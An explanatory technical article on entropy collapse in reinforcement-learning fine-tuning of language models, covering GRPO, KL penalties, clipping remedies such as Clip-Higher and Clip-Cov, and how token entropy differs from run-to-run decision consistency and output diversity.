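# Entropy collapse in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and the consistency of language-model decisions

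## What is entropy in a language model, and how does it differ from disagreement between decisions?

A large language model continues a prompt by computing a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picking one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. Because each pick is random, a model that receives the same loan application twice may approve it the first time and deny it the second. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot or a reasoning system, usually concentrates the probabilities on fewer continuations. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and researchers call it entropy collapse when reinforcement learning drives entropy to a low level.

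A model with lower entropy sometimes makes more consistent decisions, but not always. Researchers disagree about whether further training eliminates inconsistency, partly because they have measured different things under similar names. Some measure how varied a model's text is, while others measure how often two runs on the same input end in different decisions.

### Sampling and temperature

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it (Kuhn,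 Gal and Farquhar, 2023, *Semantic Uncertainty*). If one run opens with "The" and another with "Although", that early difference affects every later distribution, because the network computes them from different text in each run.

Temperature divides all the scores by a number T before softmax. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top-scoring token approaches 1, though the output of deployed systems still varies somewhat. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. For example, "top-p" sampling at 0.9 keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90% and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compute entropy from the truncated distribution because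 tokens are sampled from it. Entropy measured this way depends on both the model and its sampling settings, so figures from papers with different settings are hard to compare.

### From base model to reasoning model

Temperature leaves the network alone. Training changes the scores themselves, and it does so in stages.

A base model has gone through only pretraining, in which it learns to predict how text from a very large collection continues. Given a question, it may well answer, or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in the collection. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference tuning uses judgments of which of several responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgments and adjust the language model to score well on it. Direct preference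 optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the compared pairs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's responses with a check that a computer can run, such as comparing a result with a known answer or executing unit tests, instead of relying on preferences. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm. The model writes a group of responses to one question, the checker marks each as right or wrong, and the algorithm compares each mark with the group's average. Tokens in better-than-average responses become more probable, and tokens in worse-than-average responses become less probable, which tends to narrow the distribution. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a "policy", meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible next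 step.

Many papers use "base" for whatever checkpoint their training started from, even when that checkpoint had already been trained on another model's reasoning. "Starting checkpoint" is less misleading in those cases.

### Entropy of a token, a response and a decision

For a single token, entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over all tokens the model might produce next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A certain outcome has entropy zero. A 90/10 split has 0.33 nats, an even split between two tokens 0.69, and an even split among sixteen 2.77. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of options: e^0.69 is 2, and e^2.77 is 16.

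The same formula applies to whole responses, with the sum running over every text the model could write. There are too many texts to list, but by the chain rule of information theory, the entropy of the response equals the expected sum of the token entropies along the way. Yang and colleagues can therefore estimate it by sampling responses and averaging their summed token entropies. Dividing by length gives an average per token, and they call the exponential of that average the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. Hao and colleagues define policy entropy similarly, as token-level entropy averaged over sampled responses to a set of questions. Engineers track this quantity during reinforcement learning, and entropy collapse is a rapid fall in it.

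Entropy averaged over tokens is a poor measure of the uncertainty in any one choice. Suppose 499 tokens of a 500-token response are certain and the remaining one is equally likely to be "approve" or "deny". The average entropy is only 0.0014 nats per token and the branching factor is 1.0014, which suggests almost no variation, but half of all pairs of runs reach opposite decisions.

Disagreement between decisions can be measured by adding up the probabilities of all responses that reach the same decision and applying the entropy formula to the totals. In mathematics the grouping is easy, since two responses match if their final answers match. For free text, Kuhn and colleagues group answers by meaning and call the resulting measure semantic entropy. Two answers belong together if a small language-inference model judges that each implies the other. They labelled 300 generations by hand to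 check these judgments, and found them right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another.

Their example is a question about the capital of France. A model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94 nats. If "Rome" is replaced by "It's Paris", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings is 0.33. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) makes the general point that uncertainty over tokens conflates uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

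### Run-to-run disagreement

Decision entropy is a sound measure but not an intuitive one. The probability that two independent runs on the same input reach different decisions is easier to read:

D = 1 − Σ p_d²,

where p_d is the probability of decision d. Each squared term is the chance that both runs land on the same d, so the sum is the chance that they agree. With two options this becomes 2p(1 − p). A model that approves an application 90% of the time disagrees with itself on 18% of pairs of runs, and the maximum, at an even split, is 0.5. With more options D can go higher. In the Paris example it is 0.58 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

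For a choice between two options, decision entropy and D always rise and fall together. So the problem with using entropy as a stand-in for consistency comes from computing it over tokens or wordings rather than over decisions, not from the logarithm in its formula.

D does not measure correctness, and a model can be consistently wrong. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models before and after RLVR, and found that answers became more concentrated at every level of difficulty. On hard questions, they often concentrated on incorrect answers. Disagreement is also not always a fault. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perfectly coherent agent may answer differently when a question has several reasonable readings, or when the agent has no preference between the options.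 The paper's measure counts two responses as different only if no single agent could sincerely endorse both.

### pass@k and pass^k

When a task has a correct outcome, researchers usually report success over several runs. One measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where unit tests can identify a successful attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. It is meant for work in which each run handles a real person's request.

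If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with p = 0.9 therefore looks unreliable by pass^8, which is about 0.43, even though its pass@8 is 0.99999999.

Both have to be calculated for each task and then averaged. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that putting the pooled success rate into the formula generally gives a different number, and the difference can be very large. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) ran eleven current models eight times each on 45 auditing tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single runs. Raising that rate to the eighth power gives about 5%, but the model passed all eight runs on 44% of the tasks, because it nearly always gets some tasks right and almost never gets others right. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives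 the corresponding inequality for runs that share some hidden condition. When the success probability p varies, the average of p^k is at least the kth power of the average p.

The auditing results also show how much disagreement between runs an average success rate leaves out. Two runs disagree about success when one passes and the other fails, so the disagreement rate in the last column below is calculated from the published figures as pass@2 minus pass^2.

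| Model, in the tests by Huang and colleagues | One run passes | All 8 pass (pass^8) | At least 1 of 8 passes (pass@8) | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match on single runs and on pass@8. But GLM-5.2 passes about a sixth of the tasks every time, and Kimi K3 passes none of them every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the lowest success rate of all eleven models and also the lowest disagreement, largely because it fails the same tasks again and again. pass^k therefore mixes two things, being right and being steady, and a low value may reflect a lack of either. (The last column counts two failures as agreement, even if the two workpapers went wrong in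 different places.)

Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes as the share of all k-sized subsets of the runs that contain only successes. Raising c/n to the kth power is simpler but gives an estimate that is too high on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, uses this simpler method. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs therefore scores 0.36 on pass^20, while the subset method would score it 0. The paper reports 94% for Kimi K3 on pass@20 and 18% on pass^20, and the second figure is, if anything, too high.

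### How entropy can fall while decisions stay as scattered as before

Every complete response contains one decision, so the entropy of the response splits exactly in two:

H(response) = H(decision) + H(response given decision).

The first term measures uncertainty about what the model decides, and the second measures how much the wording and arguments still vary once the decision is fixed. In the Paris example, the 0.94 nats split into 0.33 for meaning and about 0.62 for phrasing, which don't add up exactly because of rounding.

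A model with lower entropy can make less reliable decisions. Suppose one model always approves a particular application, in any of 16 equally likely wordings. Its entropy is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, and its run-to-run disagreement is zero. A second model handles the same application with two fixed sentences, one approving and one denying, and produces each half the time. Its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, a quarter of the first model's, but its disagreement is 0.5, the maximum for two options.

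Training could move a model from the first state to the second. Entropy would fall by about 2.1 nats, a clear narrowing on the training curve, while decisions went from perfectly consistent to evenly split. It is easier to imagine a milder case, in which fine-tuning removes alternative wordings and leaves the probability of approval unchanged. In both cases, the fall in entropy does not by itself show that decisions have become more consistent.

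After RLVR, some models are less certain of the next token but vary less in their final answers. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses per question on five mathematics benchmarks, before and after RLVR, and computed entropy both per token and over final answers. For DAPO-32B, trained from a true base model, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 nats while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. For ProRL-1.5B, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 and answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

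Response length complicates the comparison. DAPO-32B's responses grew from about 1,400 tokens to 5,000. Multiplying length by average token entropy gives a rough estimate that the entropy of the whole response rose more than fivefold, while the answers became more alike. ProRL's responses got shorter, and its total entropy per response probably fell along with its answer entropy. A third comparison in the same paper looks like the reverse case. Skywork-OR1-7B has lower token entropy than AceReason-7B, which was trained from the same starting checkpoint (0.16 against 0.23), but slightly more scattered answers (0.54 against 0.50). Skywork's responses are also nearly 50% longer, so the two models have almost the same entropy per response, and the gap in their per-token averages is mostly due to length.

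Even a single token's entropy can be split exactly into three parts, as Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) show in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*: uncertainty about whether a connective such as "Wait" comes next, which connective it is if so, and which piece of substance comes next if not. In models with heavy mathematical training or distillation, connectives and formatting accounted for 26 to 41% of the positions with the highest entropy. Entropy can therefore fall during training because the model has settled on its connectives, even if the range of substantive continuations hasn't changed. The paper acknowledges that "Wait" may also send the reasoning down another path. In one distilled reasoning model, it reports 0.81 nats of mutual information between the connective and the first word of substance after it. Wording and decision are separate terms in the sum, but an early choice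 of wording can still help determine the final decision.

Further training would therefore have to eliminate the first term of the sum, and the present size of that term depends heavily on the question. On 175 short questions chosen to be clear and to leave little room for indifference, Graham and colleagues found that chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only 0.06 nats of entropy over incompatible positions in 20 samples each. On the auditing tasks, two runs of GPT-6 Astra disagree about success or failure 29% of the time.

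## Why does reinforcement learning narrow a model's outputs?

Reinforcement learning moves probability toward responses that score well. Because probabilities add up to one, the other responses become less likely overall, so some narrowing is expected. The amount depends on the size of the reward differences, whether anything holds the model near its starting point, and details of the update rule that seem minor but have large effects.

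### The optimum under a KL penalty

In RLHF, developers usually maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

which is zero when the policy π and the reference π_ref give every response y the same probability, and grows as they move apart. A coefficient β sets its strength, so the objective is expected reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

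This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Differentiate the objective with respect to each π(y), with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero. That gives ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, where r(y) is the reward, or equivalently

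π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The objective is strictly concave for any β above zero, so this optimum is unique, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the optimum's form follows from the objective, whether developers use GRPO, DPO or another training algorithm.

Suppose the reference model approves a loan application with probability 0.6 and denies it with probability 0.4, and that approval earns a reward of 1 and denial 0.8. With β = 0.1, the gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of approval by e², about 7.4. The probability of approval rises to about 0.92, and the probability that two runs disagree falls from 0.48 to 0.15. With β = 0.05, the multiplier is e⁴, the probability of approval reaches about 0.99, and the probability of disagreement falls to 0.02. This small difference in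 reward makes approval nearly certain because β divides the reward inside an exponential.

If both decisions earn the same reward, the model keeps approving 60% of the time, and disagreement stays at 0.48 however small β is.

The optimum can be less consistent than the reference model. Suppose the reference model denies an application 90% of the time, while the reward favors approval by the same 0.2. At β = 0.1, the odds of denial fall from 9 to 1.2, nearly an even split, and disagreement rises from 0.18 to 0.50. At β = 0.05, the model mostly approves, but disagreement is still 0.24. The penalized optimum therefore makes decisions more consistent when the reward favors the decision the reference model already preferred, or when it favors the opposite decision strongly enough that the model almost always chooses it.

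RLVR usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Under the formula, the probability of every correct response rises by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. The odds of being correct increase by a factor of exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, the trained model would answer it correctly 99.6% of the time. Real training doesn't behave like this, because it takes small steps based on sampled responses and the same network has to answer every question.

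Reversing the direction of the penalty, to KL(π_ref‖π), weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that one strategy still dominates once the reward gap is large enough relative to β. In the first loan example, the probability of approval under the reversed penalty is 0.85 for β = 0.1 and 0.91 for β = 0.05. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing expected reward. A KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

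In RLVR, researchers often drop the penalty. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), two of the most detailed experimental papers on entropy collapse, both omit it in their standard setup. Without a penalty, the optimum is no longer unique, because any mixture of correct responses earns full reward. The mixture the model ends up with depends on the course of training.

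### Advantage, GRPO and clipping

When GRPO compares a response with the rest of its group, the result is a number called the advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +0.58 and each incorrect one −1.73. If only two are correct, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. Every token in a response shares the response's advantage, and the update makes those tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A group with identical rewards provides no signal, which becomes a problem as a model nears perfect success.

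Sampling responses takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the remaining responses come from a slightly older version of the model, and further updates on them are "off-policy". To limit how far the model drifts from that older version, GRPO uses clipping, a technique from an earlier algorithm, PPO. Clipping depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio rises above 1 + ε for a token with positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for a token with negative advantage, the token stops contributing to the gradient. The usual value of ε is 0.2.

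### Why entropy falls when likely tokens do well

Entropy falls when training raises tokens that were already likely. A short proof in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) makes this exact. Differentiate H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) with respect to training time. Since the probabilities always sum to one, part of the derivative cancels, and the rest is

dH/dt = −Cov(ln π(a), d ln π(a)/dt).

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So entropy falls if the tokens gaining log-probability are mostly likely tokens, and rises if they are mostly unlikely.

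Cui and colleagues apply this to a single training step. In a softmax model, the change in a token's log-probability equals the change in its score, Δz(a), minus a constant that is the same for every token and has no effect on the covariance. To a first approximation, then,

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), Δz(a)).

The next step brings in the advantage. If every token in every context had its own separately adjustable score, the policy gradient would change each score by Δz(a) = η π(a) A(a), where η is the learning rate. Substituting this gives

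ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), π(a) A(a)).

For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, for an entropy of 0.50 nats. The likely token gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, the baseline is the average reward, and training takes one step with η = 1. The covariance is +0.07, and entropy drops to 0.43. If the rewards are swapped, the covariance is −0.07 and entropy rises to 0.57 instead.

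In real training the first case dominates, because a pretrained model tends to be more confident where it is right. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the covariance was large early on and stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy questions than on hard ones. It was also very uneven across tokens. In the first training step, it averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

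The same update rule shows what happens to ties when there is no KL penalty. Suppose a question has two equally good answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and a wrong answer with probability 0.3. Both good answers have the same advantage, but the rule multiplies it by π(a), so the likelier one gains more. By the time many small steps have pushed the wrong answer down to 1%, the ratio between the two good answers has grown from 2.5 to about 10. Run-to-run disagreement is then 0.18. If the ratio had stayed at 2.5, as at the KL-regularized optimum, it would be 0.42. Training can therefore settle a tie in favor of whichever option started ahead, even though the reward gives no reason to prefer it. (A costlier method, the natural policy gradient, drops the factor π(a) and would keep the ratio at 2.5.)

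This calculation applies to a table of independent options, but real networks share parameters between tokens and between questions. Shared parameters can also raise entropy. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* shows that when good and bad responses have similar gradients, penalizing the bad ones can lower the probability of every sampled response. The paper describes repeated surges of entropy while training agents.

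### A law relating entropy to performance

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming without any measures to preserve entropy. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept declining toward zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then flattened. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the first 200 steps accounted on average for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance, and the first 800 accounted for more than 90% of each.

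They found that one curve fitted all these runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on validation questions, H is the average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Since exp(H) is an effective number of next tokens, much like the branching factor of Yang and colleagues, the law is a straight line in that number. Accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a, when the number is 1 and no entropy remains. A model whose entropy has fallen from 0.25 nats to 0.02 has already made 93% of the gain that the law allows, so further training of the same kind would add little.

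The curve fitted to the first 36 steps of training the Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Replacing GRPO with either of two other algorithms did not change the curve's constants.

The curve's good fit doesn't establish that the model trades entropy for reward, which is how Cui and colleagues describe it. Accuracy rises and entropy falls over the same training steps, so a smooth curve with two free constants could link them even if neither caused the other.

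Entropy can also fall as accuracy rises because incorrect responses tend to have higher entropy than correct ones. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) found higher token entropy in incorrect responses in all 12 of the trained models. In 10 of them, the difference was statistically clear when they compared responses to the same questions. If correct responses average 0.2 nats per token and incorrect ones 0.4, raising accuracy from 30% to 70% lowers the overall average from 0.34 to 0.26, even if neither group's average changes. This effect accounts for some of the association between accuracy and entropy, but it cannot reduce entropy to zero.

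Tan and Hong offer a theoretical explanation of the trade-off that assumes training follows an idealized path through a one-parameter family of policies. Cui and colleagues caution that their law may not be universal, since researchers have found different entropy patterns with other models or off-policy data.

### Gains without the entropy loss

A direct test is to stop entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still improves. One way to do this is to add an entropy bonus to the objective. *Advantage Matching* notes that this amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, which treats every token as equally likely. The bonus is hard to tune. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, coefficients of 0.001 and below did little, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. An ordinary KL penalty also stabilized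 entropy but made performance worse.

Jin and colleagues used an adaptive version of the bonus proposed by other researchers. The bonus applies only while entropy is below a chosen threshold, and its coefficient rises at each step below the threshold and falls at each step above it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and set the threshold at 0.37 nats, the model's entropy before training. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 10% to 34%, while ordinary GRPO reached 31%.

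That counts against reading the law as proof that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. The law describes what happens when nobody intervenes.

The same paper reports many variants trained from the same starting model. Those below made four updates per batch unless the table lists a different number. Accuracy is the average over 64 responses per question.

| Training variant, in the tests by Jin and colleagues | Entropy at end (nats) | AIME 2024 | Five mathematics benchmarks | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
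|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 31.4% | 45.0% | 12.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 28.8% | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| No tokens with negative advantage | 0.015 | 27.6% | 42.3% | 10.9% |
| No tokens with positive advantage | 0.884 | 29.8% | 42.7% | 3.6% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 34.0% | 45.4% | 6.3% |
| Higher upper clipping bound | 0.539 | 33.3% | 44.0% | 5.9% |

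Final entropy varies by a factor of 60 across these runs, while average accuracy in mathematics stays between 42% and 46%. Although training used only mathematics, the runs that ended with low entropy did better on programming. Across checkpoints, Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.89 between entropy and programming accuracy, but the correlation was weak on most other benchmarks.

The table also shows that the collapse comes from positive-advantage tokens. Entropy fell furthest when training excluded negative-advantage tokens, and more than doubled from its starting level when it excluded positive-advantage ones. The paper's explanation is that likely tokens are sampled most often, so positive advantages mostly reinforce tokens that were already likely, while negative advantages mostly shift probability from them to the alternatives.

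Developers who reuse batches or train on narrow datasets can also expect entropy to collapse faster. Going from one update per batch to two cut final entropy from 0.118 to 0.023. With one update per batch but only 616 training problems, entropy ended between 0.02 and 0.03, though accuracy in mathematics changed little when those problems came from a few clusters of similar ones. The collapse also left models overconfident, and the gap in probability between right and wrong answers shrank.

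Making a single update per batch does not always prevent entropy collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO at eight updates per batch with a version limited to one, using the same model and data source. Entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero in both, mostly within 50 steps. Their one-update version used a learning rate almost three times that in Jin and colleagues' runs, which may explain the different result. Clipping cannot be the sole cause of collapse, because with one update per batch the probability ratio is always 1 and clipping never takes effect.

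### The dispute over the covariance account

Cui and colleagues checked their theory on Qwen2.5-7B by plotting the covariance between probability and advantage against the fall in entropy at each step. They write in the abstract that the two "matched exactly", but in the body of the paper they claim only that the curves show highly similar dynamics.

Jin and colleagues repeated the check on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five training setups, using the formulas for both the ordinary and the natural policy gradient. The rank correlations between covariance and entropy change were generally small. They hypothesize that the optimizer may be the reason. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, in which each score moves in proportion to its gradient, but language-model training normally uses AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step based on its recent gradients.

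A year later, Yu and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes with six RLVR methods and compared successive checkpoints. The covariance formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, and its median error in predicting the size of the change was 13%.

The two results are compatible, because they test different formulas. Yu and colleagues used the general one, −Cov(ln π, Δz), with the score changes that actually occurred between checkpoints. That formula follows from the definition of softmax and holds approximately for small changes under any optimizer. Jin and colleagues tested the version that replaces the score changes with advantages, which requires plain gradient descent and a separate score for every token. It's this replacement that appears to fail in practice. The timing differs too. Jin and colleagues correlated noisy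 changes between steps, while a comparison of checkpoints averages over many steps. (Yu and colleagues ran each method with only one random seed and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network.)

The covariance account correctly describes what a fall in entropy consists of, but it is much weaker as a forecast based on rewards. A developer who knows which tokens have high advantages can't reliably predict how far entropy will move at the next step.

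### Clip-Higher and related measures

The most common remedy changes one number in the clipping rule. *DAPO* (2025) introduced this change as Clip-Higher, because the standard rule lets rare tokens gain probability only slowly but doesn't stop common ones from approaching a probability of 1. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 drops out of the gradient once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase.

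Clip-Higher raises only the upper bound, typically from 1.2 to 1.28. This small difference compounds over successive batches. If a token's probability grows by the maximum factor with each batch, it takes about 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old bound and 16 under the new one. *DAPO* leaves the lower bound unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

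*DLER* (2025) found that the tokens clipped at the upper bound had low probability and appeared where the model was uncertain. Many were transitional words that matter for reasoning. Xu and colleagues estimated each token's effect on entropy and found that tokens clipped at the upper bound tended to raise it, while those clipped at the lower bound tended to reduce it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping shifts entropy even when the rewards are random, so some of the narrowing in an ordinary GRPO run does not depend on which answers are correct.

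Clip-Higher keeps entropy up but gives little control over where it settles. In Jin and colleagues' run, entropy rose well above its starting level. *POPE* (2026) suggests how such a rise can become an explosion. A few gradient steps on a rare successful response are too few for the model to learn it properly, but they make some of its tokens, such as "Wait", more likely and weaken the model's confidence in the usual ones. Repeated over many steps, this makes entropy explode. In other setups Clip-Higher was too weak. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reports that entropy still collapsed when the two clipping bounds were moved to steer it. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes five versions of one search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first and exploded in the next two, and Clip-Higher alone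 was not enough in the fourth.

Verma's fifth version used Clip-Cov, one of two methods that Cui and colleagues based on their covariance analysis. Clip-Cov randomly selects some high-covariance tokens, about 2 in 10,000 of all tokens, and removes them from the update. The other method, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. On Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with Clip-Higher, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. On the 7B model, the averages for all four methods were within two points of each other.

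Clip-Cov's benefit may not come from targeting covariance. Jin and colleagues removed the same share of tokens, chosen at random from those with positive advantages, and matched Clip-Cov's average accuracy in mathematics (44.9% against 45.0%), though with less entropy left at the end. Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance. Clip-Cov can also fail badly. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell from 61% to 0.2% within 400 steps as responses came to reach the length limit without giving a final answer.

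Measures of this kind are now routine in published research. By August 2025, *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, described Clip-Higher as widely introduced. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adopted it for long training runs. The documentation for verl, an open-source training library that the teams of Cui, Jin and Xu all used, includes a *Recipe* (2025) with ready-made scripts for KL-Cov. In 2026, Xu and colleagues treated an upper bound of 1.28 as the standard setting for Clip-Higher, and both they and Yu and colleagues used entropy-preserving methods as baselines. These examples come from open research, so they don't show what share of 2026 models use such measures, and they reveal little about the leading companies' own training runs. Still, a model trained with RLVR in 2026 may never have gone through the collapse that Cui and colleagues measured.

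## Which training stages reduce output diversity, and by how much?

Supervised fine-tuning can reduce output diversity without RLHF, although early accounts blamed preference tuning for the sameness of chatbot output. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reported that text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned OpenAI model, gave much more confident and less varied output than its base model. The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF", but those words were removed after evidence emerged that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. A comment on *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* cites OpenAI's description of the training as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported stronger collapse in this supervised model than in RLHF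 models, some of which had higher entropy than base models.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) presented stronger evidence that preference tuning reduces output diversity. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, and used existing models of the same size for instruction following. For each of 500 inputs, they sampled 16 responses at temperature 1 and measured how much the responses differed in word sequences, meaning and the claims they made. RLHF substantially reduced diversity compared with SFT. On some measures, even responses to different inputs became more alike. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also listed low output entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models.

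Comparing RLHF with SFT can't show how much diversity SFT had already removed from the base model. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity at every step of a controlled pipeline. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect the spread of next-token predictions differently from the variety of finished responses. Which stage is responsible therefore depends partly on how diversity is measured.

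### The branching factor of base and aligned models

Yang and colleagues compared aligned models directly with their base models, using the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. They tested base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, drawing 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories and continuations of random strings. The base models' branching factors were usually 2 to 5 times as high as those of the aligned versions. At the first positions in a response the gap was as large as 12 to 1.2. With 12 options per token, five tokens allow about 250,000 equally likely openings, and with 1.2 they allow about 2.5. (The branching factor usually falls further as a response goes on, in base models too.)

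Alignment also had a much larger effect than the other factors tested, which were model size, model generation and prompt detail. It accounted for close to 80%, or more, of the combined effect on every task. The ratios are more trustworthy than the absolute values because fifty samples miss rare continuations, which makes every branching factor somewhat too low, and because models with different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of steps.

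Sampling settings make less difference when fewer branches are available. On science questions, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removing the top-p cutoff lowered the accuracy of the base Llama-3-70B from 78.0% to 63.5%, but the aligned version only fell from 78.5% to 75.9%. Alignment reduced the drop less in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy fell from 54.0% to 37.0% in the base model and from 63.0% to 50.5% in the aligned version.

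Yang and colleagues suspect that alignment mainly teaches a model to open its responses in a certain style, with words such as "Sure", and that base models already continue such openings predictably. They tested this with an experiment called nudging, in which the base version of Llama-3-70B wrote most of the text, but the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word whenever the base model's most likely next word had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early in the response. The base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly on exam questions. So a few words in the aligned style can narrow the output of a model without alignment training.

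The design leaves some doubt about why diversity drops. The small model supplies words exactly where the base model's next word is uncertain, so some of the drop may come from removing that uncertainty, regardless of which words the small model supplies.

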